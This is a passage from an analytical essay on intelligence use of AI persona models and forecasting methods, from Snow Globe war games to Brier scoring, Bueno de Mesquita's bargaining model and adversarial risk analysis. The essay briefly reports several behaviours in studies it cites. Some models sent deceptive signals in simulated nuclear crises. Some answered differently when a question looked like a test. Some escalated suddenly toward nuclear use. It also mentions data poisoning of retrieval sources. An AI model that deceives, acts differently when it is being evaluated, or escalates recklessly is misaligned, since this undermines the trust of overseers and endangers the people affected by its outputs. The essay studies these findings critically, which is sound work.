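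The best public account of intelligence officers working with personas comes from Snow Globe, a war-gaming system built by In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that the CIA helped to found. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), written by staff from both organisations for the CIA's journal, describes how the team built personas of historical foreign leaders for some games. They used public sources such as Wikipedia for information about each leader's politics, leadership style and way of making decisions. They found that a written description in the prompt gave them much more control than the choice of model did, and they were exploring document retrieval as a further improvement.

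Besides writing a prompt, developers can train the model further on examples of how the leader speaks or decides. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* recommends training on specialised datasets so that models can emulate particular roles. For a foreign leader, most of the available examples are public statements. There are fewer examples of decisions, and the discussions behind them are usually secret.

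### An answer without a table

An expert who disagreed with a number in APOLLO's model of the strike could find it in a table, edit it and see how the forecast changed.

A persona model of the same leader has no such table. Its assumptions are spread across billions of internal numbers, none of which is labelled as a belief about strike organisers. If the analyst asks how likely the leader would be to leave the organisers alone before a crackdown, the model may well answer "about 5%", but it generates that figure as it generates any other text, and its other answers need not be consistent with it. If the analyst then tells it to assume 30% instead, its forecast of repression may rise by the right amount, by too much or not at all.

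The model also generates the reasons the persona gives, so they may not be what produced its answer. Suppose the persona says it will wait out the strike because the army is unreliable. The state of the army may have produced that answer, but so may a word in the profile, the order of the options, or the way most strikes end in the texts the model was trained on. The analyst can check by telling the model that the army is loyal and asking again. If the persona still waits, and now cites the economy, the army was probably not what produced the first answer. If it switches to repression, the army does affect the answer, though other things may too.

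Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, told Bajak that no president would accept "the black box just told me so" as an explanation. A persona model is just as opaque, but its opacity is easier to overlook because it always produces a reason, usually a fluent one. Experiments on trust can test how such explanations affect readers.

### Models and student teams in the same crises

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with students at American universities who had taken part in four crisis simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each team represented one government or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. After discussing the results, the teams in all but the wildfire simulation chose again. The researchers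 gave the models the same briefings and menus and counted how often they picked the same action as the students.

| Model | Same choice as the students, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Gemini matched the students on 34 of 63 decisions in the first round and 15 of 45 in the second. Choosing at random from three to six options would match them between 17% and 33% of the time. The best models clearly beat that in the first round, but in the second, no model did better than a random choice among three options.

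Part of the drop may come from the study's design. The students knew the outcome of the first round before they chose again. The published prompt has a model give its choices for both rounds in a single answer, so the models seem to have made their second choices without that information. A persona model in daily use would receive news as it arrived and might do better.

The study has other limits for analysts. The participants were students, who may choose differently from a foreign leader or an expert on one. Each role apparently had only one team, so we don't know how often two teams of students would agree, and 54% might be close to the most that anyone could achieve. The prompt also described the model as a think tank analyst making decisions for every government in the simulation. A model playing one leader from a detailed profile might behave differently.

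For every model, the most common main argument for its choices was strategic stability and de-escalation, which accounted for 34–38% of explanations. Yet all six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students' choices also became more severe. The models' more severe actions don't necessarily contradict their explanations, because the researchers' category also includes deterrence and the balance of power. A model that sent warships to deter an attack could count as arguing for stability. It is clearer that the models seldom justified an action in openly adversarial terms, so an analyst who asks one to speak as a leader who wants to dominate a neighbour may get diplomatic language instead.

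### Earlier tests and newer models

Older models seemed to have the opposite fault. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment in which eight simulated countries chose from 27 actions over a 14-day crisis. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons. A 2024 comparison using a crisis between the United States and China also found the models significantly more aggressive than national security experts. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that the models also reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents, which is a bad sign for a tool meant to distinguish between leaders.

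In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne had newer models play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. The models deceived each other by sending signals that did not match their actions, and they reasoned about what the other side believed. Payne also noticed that the models behaved much like their predecessors from the same companies in an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. In that study, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it was disastrous.

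If a model's habits carry over from one game to another, they may also carry over into a persona. The same foreign leader could then seem ruthless when played by one company's model and conciliatory when played by another's. Defense One reported that Ellis wants the CIA to use several suppliers, so the agency could face this problem in practice.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (October 2026) tested newer models on a different task, predicting what happens when several actors move at once. It used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were exactly correct.

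| Model or method | Knows every power's orders | Knows only one power's orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with further training | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Assume that all orders succeed as written | 51.1% | – |

Further training made a large difference. The small Qwen model beat both GPT-6 models, which had no further training. When every order was known, even the crude rule in the last row beat the GPT-6 models. All three models did far worse when they were not given the other players' orders, which is the position of an analyst trying to read a foreign government. The study also included forecasts on Polymarket, a prediction market. There LightGBM, a standard statistical learning program, was right 68.8% of the time when given every actor's action, against 54.6% for GPT-6 Sol and 66.1% for the best trained language model.

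None of these studies tests a persona of a living leader against that leader's decisions. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which studies language models in war games, told SIGNAL Media that how well the models can replicate an adversary is a "much harder question" than how well they can play.

### Tests an analyst can run

Analysts can't see the assumptions inside a persona model, so they have to infer them from its behaviour. The simplest test is to repeat the question. Suppose the persona of the strike leader answers 20 times and chooses repression in 6 of them. Reporting this as a 30% chance of repression would be a mistake for two reasons.

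The first is that 20 runs are few. The usual margin of error for 6 out of 20 is about 20 percentage points either way, so the model's underlying rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. With 500 runs, the margin would shrink to about 4 points, but the result would still measure how often this model writes "repress", not how likely the leader is to do it.

The second is that the rate depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely word. When the answer is a single word and there are two options, the rule is:

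new odds = old odds ^ (1 ÷ temperature)

At a temperature of 1, a model that chooses to wait 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. At 0.5 the odds are squared and at 2 they are replaced by their square root:

| Temperature | Wait | Repress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |

Every row has the same leader and evidence. Repeated runs are still worth doing, because an analyst who sees only one answer cannot know whether the next would contradict it.

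Rewording the question tests whether the answer depends on the facts or on the phrasing. The analyst writes several versions that contain the same information, changes the order of the options, and runs each version many times. If one version produces repression in 6 of 20 runs and another in 14 of 20, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the forecast depends on the wording. Models may also answer differently when a question looks like a test, as *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found for judgments about war. Analysts should therefore phrase test questions like ordinary ones.

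An analyst can test whether the profile has any effect by giving the model the leader's real profile, then the same profile with the attitude to risk reversed, then a profile of an unremarkable head of government. If all three personas make the same choice, the model is probably responding to the situation and not to the profile. Something similar happened in Snow Globe, where Mistral 7B, a small model, often leaned towards diplomacy even when its persona called for something else. A larger model did so less. Brennan and colleagues were also surprised by how alike their personalised assistants were in a trial game.

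Analysts can also test the model by removing the leader's name and leaving the rest of the profile unchanged. If the answers change, the model is using information about that leader from outside the profile. Some of that information may be accurate, but the analyst did not choose it and cannot see it.

### Why past events are a weak test

Asking a persona about a decision the leader has already made is a poor test of its accuracy if the model's training data includes the outcome. Suppose an analyst sets up a persona of Khrushchev as he was in the summer of 1962 and asks whether he will put missiles in Cuba. The persona correctly answers yes, whereas the CIA's analysts got this wrong that September. But the model was trained on hundreds of accounts of the missile crisis, and would give the same answer with no understanding of Khrushchev. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the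 correct answer is hardly evidence of understanding.

Telling the model to forget everything after August 1962 does not remove what it has learned. Its answers may leave out the Cuban missile crisis but still emphasise missiles more than anyone did at the time. Changing the countries' names helps only if the model does not recognise the story, and the story of a superpower secretly shipping missiles to an island near its rival is easy to recognise.

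Many convenient test sets have this weakness, because the outcomes may be in the model's training data. In-Q-Tel connected Snow Globe to a collection of 496 historical crises, which is a useful source of games but a poor test of the model. The elections in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* include those of 2016 and 2020, whose results appear many times in any recent model's training data. Solopova and colleagues mostly avoided this problem, because their scenarios were recent and fictional and the students' choices were probably not online.

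A better test uses events from after the model's training data ends. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models about the war in Iran at successive points in early 2026. On 3 March Mojtaba Khamenei became Supreme Leader after his predecessor's death. The models commonly reasoned that a new leader who took power under attack could not risk looking willing to compromise. They also expected the foreign attack to temporarily unite a divided country. On 6 March Iran apologised to neighbouring countries. Few people would have predicted the apology from the models' reasoning alone, though it does not refute that reasoning, because apologising to neighbours is not a concession to the attackers.

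Few recent events are available for testing a persona model of any one leader. A model that retrieves documents may find a report of the outcome, and the supplier may replace the model with one trained on newer data. Analysts can avoid the last two problems by freezing the documents, recording the model's version and saving its answer before the event occurs.

### A persona that believes the speeches

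When a leader is lying, his speeches give a language model good material for imitating the lie. In September 1962 the Soviet government announced that it had no need to place its missiles in other countries such as Cuba. If analysts had had a language model that spoke as Khrushchev, that statement would have been among the most relevant documents available to it, and the model would probably have repeated the claim in confident language.

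Language models do this kind of imitation well. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) gave a model tweets by individual members of Congress, and the model produced new tweets that were largely indistinguishable from the real ones. This shows that a model can learn a politician's public voice. Researchers can then compare the model of a member of Congress with that member's votes, which are public. A model of a foreign leader is harder to check because the leader's discussions with generals are not public.

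Leaving out the speeches would also be a mistake, as Davis's second model of Saddam Hussein showed. It is hard to judge which speeches to believe, and a retrieval system picks passages that resemble the question without judging whether they are believable. If an analyst asks about an attack and the files contain 200 speeches promising peace and one intercepted order to prepare for war, most of what the model receives will come from the speeches.

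One remedy is to build two personas, one from the leader's public statements and one from private remarks and secret reports, and to look at where their answers differ. This requires good sources close to the leader. It also offers some protection against data poisoning, in which an adversary plants material for the model to find. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will produce much more disinformation and fabrication, and argues that human sources will become more valuable because officers can test their reliability over time.

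### The case for using one

A persona model can be useful even if most of its answers are wrong. If an analyst asks it why a leader might do something unexpected and it gives five reasons, four of them can be worthless, as long as the analyst recognises the fifth and looks for evidence.

There is a little evidence that using a language model to speak as the adversary works. In April 2025 Brennan and colleagues ran a war game in which six people consulted AI assistants based on GPT-4o. The assistants had temperaments, such as "Aggressor" or "Pacifist", but did not play foreign leaders. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey, probably three people out of four, said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. All the respondents thought their assistant "seemed accurate", but the game had no check on whether it was. Only one player, the most experienced with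 AI, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

Speed and breadth are easier to demonstrate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* points out that language models can process more material than people can, and do it faster. A human team can run a war game once or twice, but Hogan and Brennen (2024) designed Snow Globe, described in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, to play the same game many times and show a range of outcomes. A small country with no full-time specialist could have a persona within an hour. Weissgold told Bajak that she expected war-gaming to be a "killer app" for the technology.

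*Managing Escalation* also credits the models with generating ideas free of human bias, which is doubtful. They learned from human writing, and in Solopova and colleagues' simulations they agreed with one another slightly more than with the students. Five personas that give the same answer may be little more than one opinion. A fast answer also doesn't speed up the rest of the work. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* notes that rigorous analysis is harder to speed up than the processing of satellite images or public data.

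A persona model is therefore more useful early in an analysis than at the end. At Davis's war game in July 1990, the officials could have used one in the first five minutes to raise the idea that Saddam might not be bluffing. They would still have had to decide whether the troops on the border were evidence for it.

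## Testing whether the model predicts

An official can use a persona model's suggestion without trusting it much, because it only has to be worth checking. Using a numerical forecast requires more trust. If a network gives a 13% chance of repression, the official needs to know how accurate such forecasts have been. To find out, somebody has to record the forecasts before the events, score them afterwards, and compare the scores with those of a much simpler method.

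### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a government will test a missile this month, and the test takes place. The score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The model also gives a 70% chance that a ceasefire will collapse, but the ceasefire holds, so the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The average is 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% every time.

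Forecasters do best under this rule if they report what they believe. An analyst who thinks an event is 70% likely, and is right about that, can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% to be safe raises it to 0.25.

The score on a single forecast means very little, since a 70% forecast should be wrong three times in ten. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, could compare forecasters reliably because they had more than 150,000 forecasts, made by 743 people about 199 events over two years. An analyst with a model of one leader may collect only a dozen forecasts in that time.

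### Why a score needs a baseline

Suppose a government attacks its neighbour in one month out of twenty. Someone who forecasts a 5% chance every month, knowing nothing else about the place, will have an average Brier score of about 0.048 (lower is better). A model that scores 0.06 does far better than someone who always says 50%, who scores 0.25, but worse than the constant 5% forecast. Counting correct calls is even more misleading, because someone who always says "no attack" is right 95% of the time but misses every attack.

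For slow-moving politics, the natural baseline is a forecast that nothing will change. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) tested the newer version of his bargaining model against this baseline. He gave the model 1980 data on about 100 countries and had it forecast how democratic each would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, in every year up to 2008. The table shows the average error in points.

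| Period | Newer bargaining model | No change since 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 |

In the first decade, the baseline forecast of no change since 1980 was twice as accurate as the model. Bueno de Mesquita explains that the model forecast changes too early, and that they came only when the Cold War ended. He may be right, but an official who had relied on the model in 1983 would have been wrong for years. The model's lead over the baseline after 1990 is more impressive, although by 2008, 28 years on, a forecast of no change was easy to beat.

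### Known and unknown outcomes

The model used no data from after 1980, but Bueno de Mesquita, who built it, ran the test about thirty years later, when he knew that the Soviet bloc had collapsed. He took one of the inputs, each government's flexibility, from a theory that he and a colleague had published in 2009, also knowing the outcome. Nothing suggests that they adjusted the theory to fit the collapse, but a test on past events cannot rule that out.

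A model can fit a leader's past decisions by chance, even if its builder doesn't cheat. If a leader has made five yes-or-no decisions and a team tries 32 versions of a model, each no better than a coin toss, then on average one version will match all five decisions, because 2⁵ = 32. The team can keep that version and use it to explain every choice the leader has made, but its chance of correctly forecasting the sixth is still 50%. If the team had chosen one of these worthless versions before the first decision, the chance of five correct forecasts would have been about 3%.

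Bueno de Mesquita considers real-time prediction a demanding test because researchers cannot fit their arguments to results that do not exist yet. He adds that few theories of international relations are ever tested this way. In a test on past events, a language model may have learned the outcome from its training data, and a person who builds a model remembers it from the news.

APOLLO's builders drew the same line. Of the eleven models that Sticha and colleagues list, six were about questions whose answers nobody knew when the team built the model:

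- a domestic threat;
- a peace or ceasefire negotiation;
- the use of weapons of mass destruction;
- a currency devaluation;
- the founding of a new caliphate;
- the planning of operations inside a terrorist cell.

The team fitted the other five models to past events: an invasion, the national strike, missile testing, a dispute over territory, and support for the American war on terrorism. Sticha and colleagues acknowledge that these five cannot be validated in the same way. They intended to see whether a model of a past event would also work for a different leader in a similar situation, which would be a fairer test than the original fit.

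They also planned to compare the six forward-looking models with what happened, but their 2005 paper reports no results. Six cases would have been too few to show much anyway. If each required a yes-or-no prediction, flipping a coin would get at least five right about 11% of the time.

### The bargaining model's record at the CIA

Bueno de Mesquita's original model has a much longer record. It forecasts the outcome of a contest between factions from their positions, power and priorities. Stanley Feder, who spent twenty years as a political analyst at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council, evaluated its use there. By Bueno de Mesquita's account, Feder found the model accurate in about 90% of more than 1,700 cases. In a chapter from the same year, Bueno de Mesquita gives the same rate for more than 1,200 tests.

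Feder used archery terms to distinguish forecasts that were on target, meaning in the neighbourhood of the right outcome, from those that hit the bull's-eye. The model was on target about 90% of the time and hit the bull's-eye about 60% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita admits that what this means "is not as clear as I would like", because most of the assessments do not explain how accuracy was measured. In the earlier example of a missile programme, the model forecasts 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the parties then settle on 68, the forecast could be a bull's-eye, a near miss or a failure, depending on how close it must be to count as each. It also matters whether those limits were set before the result was known.

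The forecasting researcher Kesten Green objected in 2002 that the experts who supplied the model's data were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out half of Feder's findings. The experts hit the bull's-eye only half as often as the model, and when the two disagreed, the model was right.

The reply is fair about precision, but the claim about disagreements is weaker than it sounds. If the model had been on target every time the experts missed, and had never missed when they were on target, its success rate would have been higher than theirs by the share of cases in which they disagreed. The two rates were about equal, so the disagreements were either rare or mostly about where inside the target the outcome would land. The model seems to have added precision to forecasts that were already broadly right.

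### Tetlock's objections

Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasts, reviewed Bueno de Mesquita's book *The Predictioneer's Game* in 2009. He called Bueno de Mesquita's record impressive and said few social scientists track the accuracy of their predictions as he does. But he thought a 90% success rate meant nothing by itself. A meteorologist can match it by always predicting no rain in Phoenix, and a forecaster who always predicts war will predict every war that occurs. Tetlock wanted the method tested against others in peer-reviewed journals.

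In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita answers that the CIA's questions were much harder than predicting whether it will rain in Phoenix. The declassified examples include who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, what the Philippines would do about American bases, and whether a coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These questions were hard, but readers cannot tell from these examples how many of the others were easy, or whether analysts used the model only for questions that suited it. Bueno de Mesquita's warning about alliances applies here, since a record of selected cases can mislead readers about the rest. When he wrote, the years in which the CIA asked the questions were still secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to match forecasts with outcomes.

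His better answer to the complaint about unpublished forecasts is that he and others have published hundreds of predictions in peer-reviewed outlets. Journals generally accepted these before anyone knew the outcome, so they could not have selected them for being right. In his 2009 book, he also correctly predicted that the Copenhagen climate summit would fail, and he had submitted the manuscript in the late summer of 2008, more than a year before the summit. However, he chose these topics and marked some of the results himself. In an epilogue to the paperback, he judged his forecasts about Pakistan "quite accurate". Scores from an independent judge using a fixed rule would be more convincing.

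Tetlock also argued that beating individual experts is not much of an achievement, because a simple average of their opinions often beats them too. Bueno de Mesquita replied that governments rely on experts, so improving on them is useful. He still called Tetlock's objection "the telling challenge" and went on to test it.

### Comparing the model with an average of its own inputs

The bargaining model gets its numbers from experts, and much of the answer may already be in them. The obvious baseline is therefore to average the actors' positions, weighting each by power times salience. In the missile example the weights are 40 for the army at 0, 80 for the leader at 60, and 40 for the ruling party at 100:

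(40 × 0 + 80 × 60 + 40 × 100) ÷ 160 = 55

The full model gives 60. If a generous judge counts anything within ten points as correct, both methods will usually get the same result.

Bueno de Mesquita made the comparison in 2011 on issues that the European Union had already decided. An earlier project had collected experts' estimates for 162 of them, and the political scientist Christopher Achen had found that the weighted average did about as well as any complex model, or better. Another nine issues came with estimates of resolve, the extra input that the newer model needs. The 162 lacked those estimates, so Bueno de Mesquita had to give every government a middling resolve of 50. The table shows average errors on the 100-point scale when all governments are treated as equally powerful.

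| Issues | Newer model | Original model | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with data on resolve | 8.9 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| 37 with no existing policy to fall back on | 16.9 | 29.4 | 19.4 |
| 111 new issues | 23.4 | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| All 162 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 22.5 |

The original model, which earned the reputation at the CIA, did worse than the average in every row. The newer model did clearly better than the average on the nine issues and the 37, and about as well as the average on the larger sets. (The 37 and the 111 overlap, and both belong to the 162.) The newer model and the average gave the same forecast on 63 of the 162 issues. According to Bueno de Mesquita, a rival bargaining model that other researchers published in 2010 had an average error of 19.5 on the full set, lower than both the newer model and the average.

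Bueno de Mesquita argues that the European Union is the wrong place to judge models of coercive bargaining because its members routinely trade favours. The 37 issues come closest to coercive bargaining, since governments had no agreed policy to return to if talks failed. His explanation fits the pattern in the table, which he predicted from the theory.

But the newer model's lead depends on choices about the inputs. The researchers who collected the data measured influence with a voting-power index wherever a majority could decide. With their weights, the newer model's average error on all 162 issues is 25.8, against 23.7 for the weighted average, and on the 37 issues the two are tied at 19.7. Resolve matters even more. When Bueno de Mesquita replaced the experts' estimates of resolve with 50 on the nine issues, the error rose from 8.9 to about 22, almost double that of the simple average.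 Resolve is a valuable input if experts can judge it before a negotiation ends, but if they judged it with the result in mind, the forecasts were partly based on the outcome they were meant to predict.

Nobody has published the same comparison for the CIA's cases, which may well have involved enough coercion to favour the original model. To find out, the agency would have to compute the average for each case from the position, power and salience figures its analysts supplied, and count how often it hit the bull's-eye.

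### Adversarial risk analysis

Bueno de Mesquita's newer model assumes that the actors' positions and power are common knowledge among them. An analyst studying a secretive leader may prefer adversarial risk analysis, which does not require this assumption. The analyst models the opponent's choice, describes their own uncertainty about the opponent's beliefs and preferences, and derives probabilities for what the opponent will do. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) explains the simplest case.

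A leader is deciding whether to attack. Success is worth 1 to him, failure is worth 0, and leaving things as they are is worth u, a value between 0 and 1. If he thinks an attack would succeed with probability p, attacking is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. He attacks if p is greater than u, so u is also the lowest chance of success he would accept.

Suppose the analyst's best guess is that he wants at least a 60% chance and believes he has 50%. If both figures were exact, he would certainly not attack. But they are guesses about someone else's mind. The analyst might say that the gap between p and u follows a bell curve centred on −0.10. The probability of an attack is the share of the curve above zero, and it depends on the curve's spread:

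| Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.20 | 31% |
| 0.40 | 40% |

All three rows use the same best guess about the leader. Only the analyst's confidence differs, and that changes the forecast from negligible to alarming. As the uncertainty grows, the forecast approaches 50%, which is far too high if this government attacks in one month out of twenty. An analyst can correct for this by starting from a distribution that reflects how rarely attacks happen, but must remember to do so.

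### The 2024 experiment

Gomez and colleagues tested whether people forecast better this way than when someone just asks them for a probability. In April 2019 they brought 96 people into a laboratory in Spain, in four sessions of 24. About half had been to university. Participants forecast whether, within 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, the head of Coca-Cola would announce a cannabis drink, and Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition. Part of each person's payment depended on how accurate their forecasts were.

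For each question, participants chose answers in steps of ten percentage points. They first gave the probability that the person would act. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the person would act, and the actual chance of success. Finally, they answered the original question again.

The researchers combined the two middle answers in four ways. With the leader above, whose figures are 0.5 and 0.6, the four rules give very different forecasts:

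| Rule | Formula | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better option | 1 if p > u, 0 if p < u | 0% |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Bell curve, here with a spread of 0.20 | 31% |
| Proportional choice | p ÷ (p + u) | 45% |
| Logit choice | eᵖ ÷ (eᵖ + eᵘ) | 48% |

In the experiment, people who said they knew more about a subject got a narrower bell curve.

The last three rules had better Brier scores than the direct answers. The rule that the person always takes the better option did worse, because its forecasts were nearly all 0% or 100%, and a wrong forecast at either extreme scores 1. None of the methods did well. About half of the scores from each of the four rules were worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%.

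The gain may have little to do with modelling an opponent. Since p and u lie between 0 and 1, the logit rule cannot give a forecast below 27% or above 73%, which limits the damage from overconfidence whatever the participant believes about Theresa May. Gomez and colleagues observe that the rules seemed to help the worst forecasters and harm the best. A good control would be to move each person's direct answer halfway to 50%, which requires no model of an opponent. For someone who says 90% about an event that does not happen, this improves the score from 0.81 to 0.49. The status quo would also be a useful baseline, since a forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.01 when it does not happen.

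There is better evidence that breaking up the question makes people think. About 30% of the initial direct answers contradicted the same person's later ones. For instance, someone might call an election likely but put May's chance of winning below the minimum they thought she would accept. When Gomez and colleagues repeated the question, around 30% of answers changed, and those improved by 0.05 on average. They also averaged the recombined forecasts of participants who had been consistent on all three questions and got a score of 0.194. That is better than 0.25, but averaging alone usually improves a score, and three questions are very few.

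Predicting a tennis player's schedule is also an easy test for a method meant for adversaries who hide their plans. Gomez and colleagues would like to see the method tested against role-playing, which did well in Green's experiments compared with both game theory and unaided judgment.

### Networks against a well-run crowd

A much larger dataset exists for ordinary geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament that the US government began in 2010. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) compares several ways of improving the project's forecasts, using 694,442 of them made by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions. One question was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011.

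The simplest method was a weighted average. It used recent forecasts and gave more weight to people who had been accurate before and who updated often. Martin then pushed the average, p, away from 50%:

adjusted forecast = p^1.5 ÷ (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5)

An average of 80% becomes 89%. The competing methods were Bayesian networks and logistic regression, a standard statistical method. They predicted each outcome from an individual forecast and up to three other facts: the forecast's distance from the crowd's view, the days remaining, and the forecaster's past record.

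Martin measured success by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher forecast to an event that happened than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Method | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Weighted and adjusted average | 0.985 |
| Bayesian network | 0.940 |
| Logistic regression | 0.839 |

Networks that learned how the facts depended on one another did no better than those that treated the facts as independent. Martin suggests that the average already contained most of the useful information, and that the networks lost some of it because they had to sort continuous numbers into a few bins.

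This result doesn't show how well APOLLO predicts, because Martin's networks combine other people's forecasts and contain no leader, aims or options. AUC also measures only how well a method ranks events by likelihood, not whether its probabilities are accurate. A method that gave 2% to every event that happened and 1% to every event that did not would get a perfect AUC but a very poor Brier score. Pushing the average away from 50% changes the probabilities but not their order, so it cannot have produced the average's high AUC.

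The result does set a demanding baseline. An intelligence service can organise a crowd without building a model of anybody, and Martin cites evidence that the project's forecasters were more accurate than professional analysts with access to secrets. A network that takes two days of experts' time should have to beat such a crowd on the same questions. It might do so where the crowd has no precedent to go on. W., the CIA analyst, writes that even the most seasoned analyst can only guess when forecasting a break from the norm. Services want adversary models for those cases, but there are too few of them to score the models quickly.

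### Judging a model by its form and its ranges

Davis draws a different conclusion from the shortage of cases. He argues in his 2003 paper in Kulick and Davis that models like his cannot be validated in the usual way. He would judge them by whether their form is reasonable and whether their results honestly reflect the range of possible answers. He has a point about single forecasts because, as he notes in his 2002 paper, random factors would cause significant variation even if the model of the adversary were as correct as it could be. One wrong forecast therefore does not refute the model.

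The weighted sum that gave a leader with no usable weapons an 80% chance of escalating fails his standard because its form is wrong. A flat forecast of 2.5% for repression in the strike example also fails, because another expert's number would give 13%.

Davis's test does not reject either model of Saddam Hussein. In July 1990, analysts could make a reasonable case that he wanted debt relief or that he wanted greatness, and one of those models was about to be badly wrong. Davis wanted officials to keep both, but they also needed to know how much weight to give each. In the example of troops on a neighbour's border, reassurance was the better policy only if the ambitious model had less than about a 7% chance of being right. An honest range of 2% to 25% would pass Davis's test, but it would not show which policy was better because it extends to both sides of that threshold.

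The September 1962 estimate might have passed too, because its form was sensible and it called the missiles unlikely rather than impossible. A range of 0% to 100% would always pass. Unless the standard also rewards narrow ranges, the safest model to build is one that makes no definite predictions.

Ranges can be tested, however, if there are enough of them. Suppose a service's models produce 20 separate forecasts, each giving an event a 10% to 30% chance. About two to six of the events should happen. If twelve happen, the ranges were almost certainly wrong, because even at 30% each the chance of twelve or more is about 1 in 200. The service would have to pool forecasts about many leaders to reach 20 in a reasonable time, and one bad model could still go unnoticed in a good overall result.

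## Showing the explanation and measuring its effect on trust

A service may need years to collect enough forecasts to score a model. Until then, people judge the model largely by the explanations that come with its forecasts. An explanation can take at least six forms, and each leaves something out.

| Form | What the reader learns | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Influence diagram | Which factors affect the decision | How much each one matters |
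| Decision table | What follows from each combination of factors | Where the entries came from |
| Short account of the rejected options | Why the adversary prefers one option | How close the others came |
| Ranked list of factors | Which facts would change the forecast most | In which direction they would change it |
| Single probability | How likely the event is | The reasons, and any disagreement about them |
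| Conversation | Answers to the reader's own questions | Whether the stated reasons produced the forecast |

### One forecast in three forms

In Davis's Model 2, Saddam Hussein saw little risk in conquering Kuwait. Davis's 2002 paper in Kulick and Davis presents this judgment as both a diagram and a table.

In the diagram, three factors determine the risks: how likely the United States is to defend Kuwait, how likely it is to send forces to Saudi Arabia, and what would happen if it did. These depend on others, including American warnings, Saudi permission, and the resolve of President Bush, Congress and the allies. An official can learn from the diagram that warnings matter to Saddam, but not whether one more would stop him, because the arrows don't show how strong each influence is.

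The decision table gives a result for each case. These are four of its 20 rows:

| Likelihood that US defends Kuwait | Likelihood that US sends forces to Saudi Arabia | Consequences if it does | Arab attitudes | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Marginal | Bad | Very low |
| Low | High | Marginal | Bad | Marginal |
| Low | High | Bad | Bad | High |
| High | Any | Any | Any | Very high |

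The official can now see how much depends on whether Saddam expects American troops in Saudi Arabia. The table also includes Arab attitudes to the invasion, which the diagram omits. But "low" in the first column is the modellers' guess about what Saddam thought of Bush's resolve, and the table doesn't distinguish that guess from evidence such as an intercepted conversation.

A short account of the same forecast might read: "Waiting leaves Iraq poor while its enemies squeeze it. Seizing a strip of the border would bring the same condemnation for a smaller prize. Taking all of Kuwait solves the money problem, and the Americans will probably tire of the Gulf before Iraq gives in." This version is the easiest for an official to remember and repeat in a meeting, but it also leaves out the most. The word "probably" replaces several columns of the table. The account doesn't say what Saddam would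 do if the Saudis let the Americans in, as they soon did, or mention that Model 1, which shares many of the same facts, predicts a bluff.

### Reasons that open

Davis complained that an analyst who has to explain a large network may only be able to say that there is a lot going on, but "this is what the model says". His remedy was the cognitive model, which has a few top-level reasons, each broken down into a few more. He wanted the top-level reasons to be factors that leaders naturally talk about, and warned against technical variables that look objective but are very uncertain.

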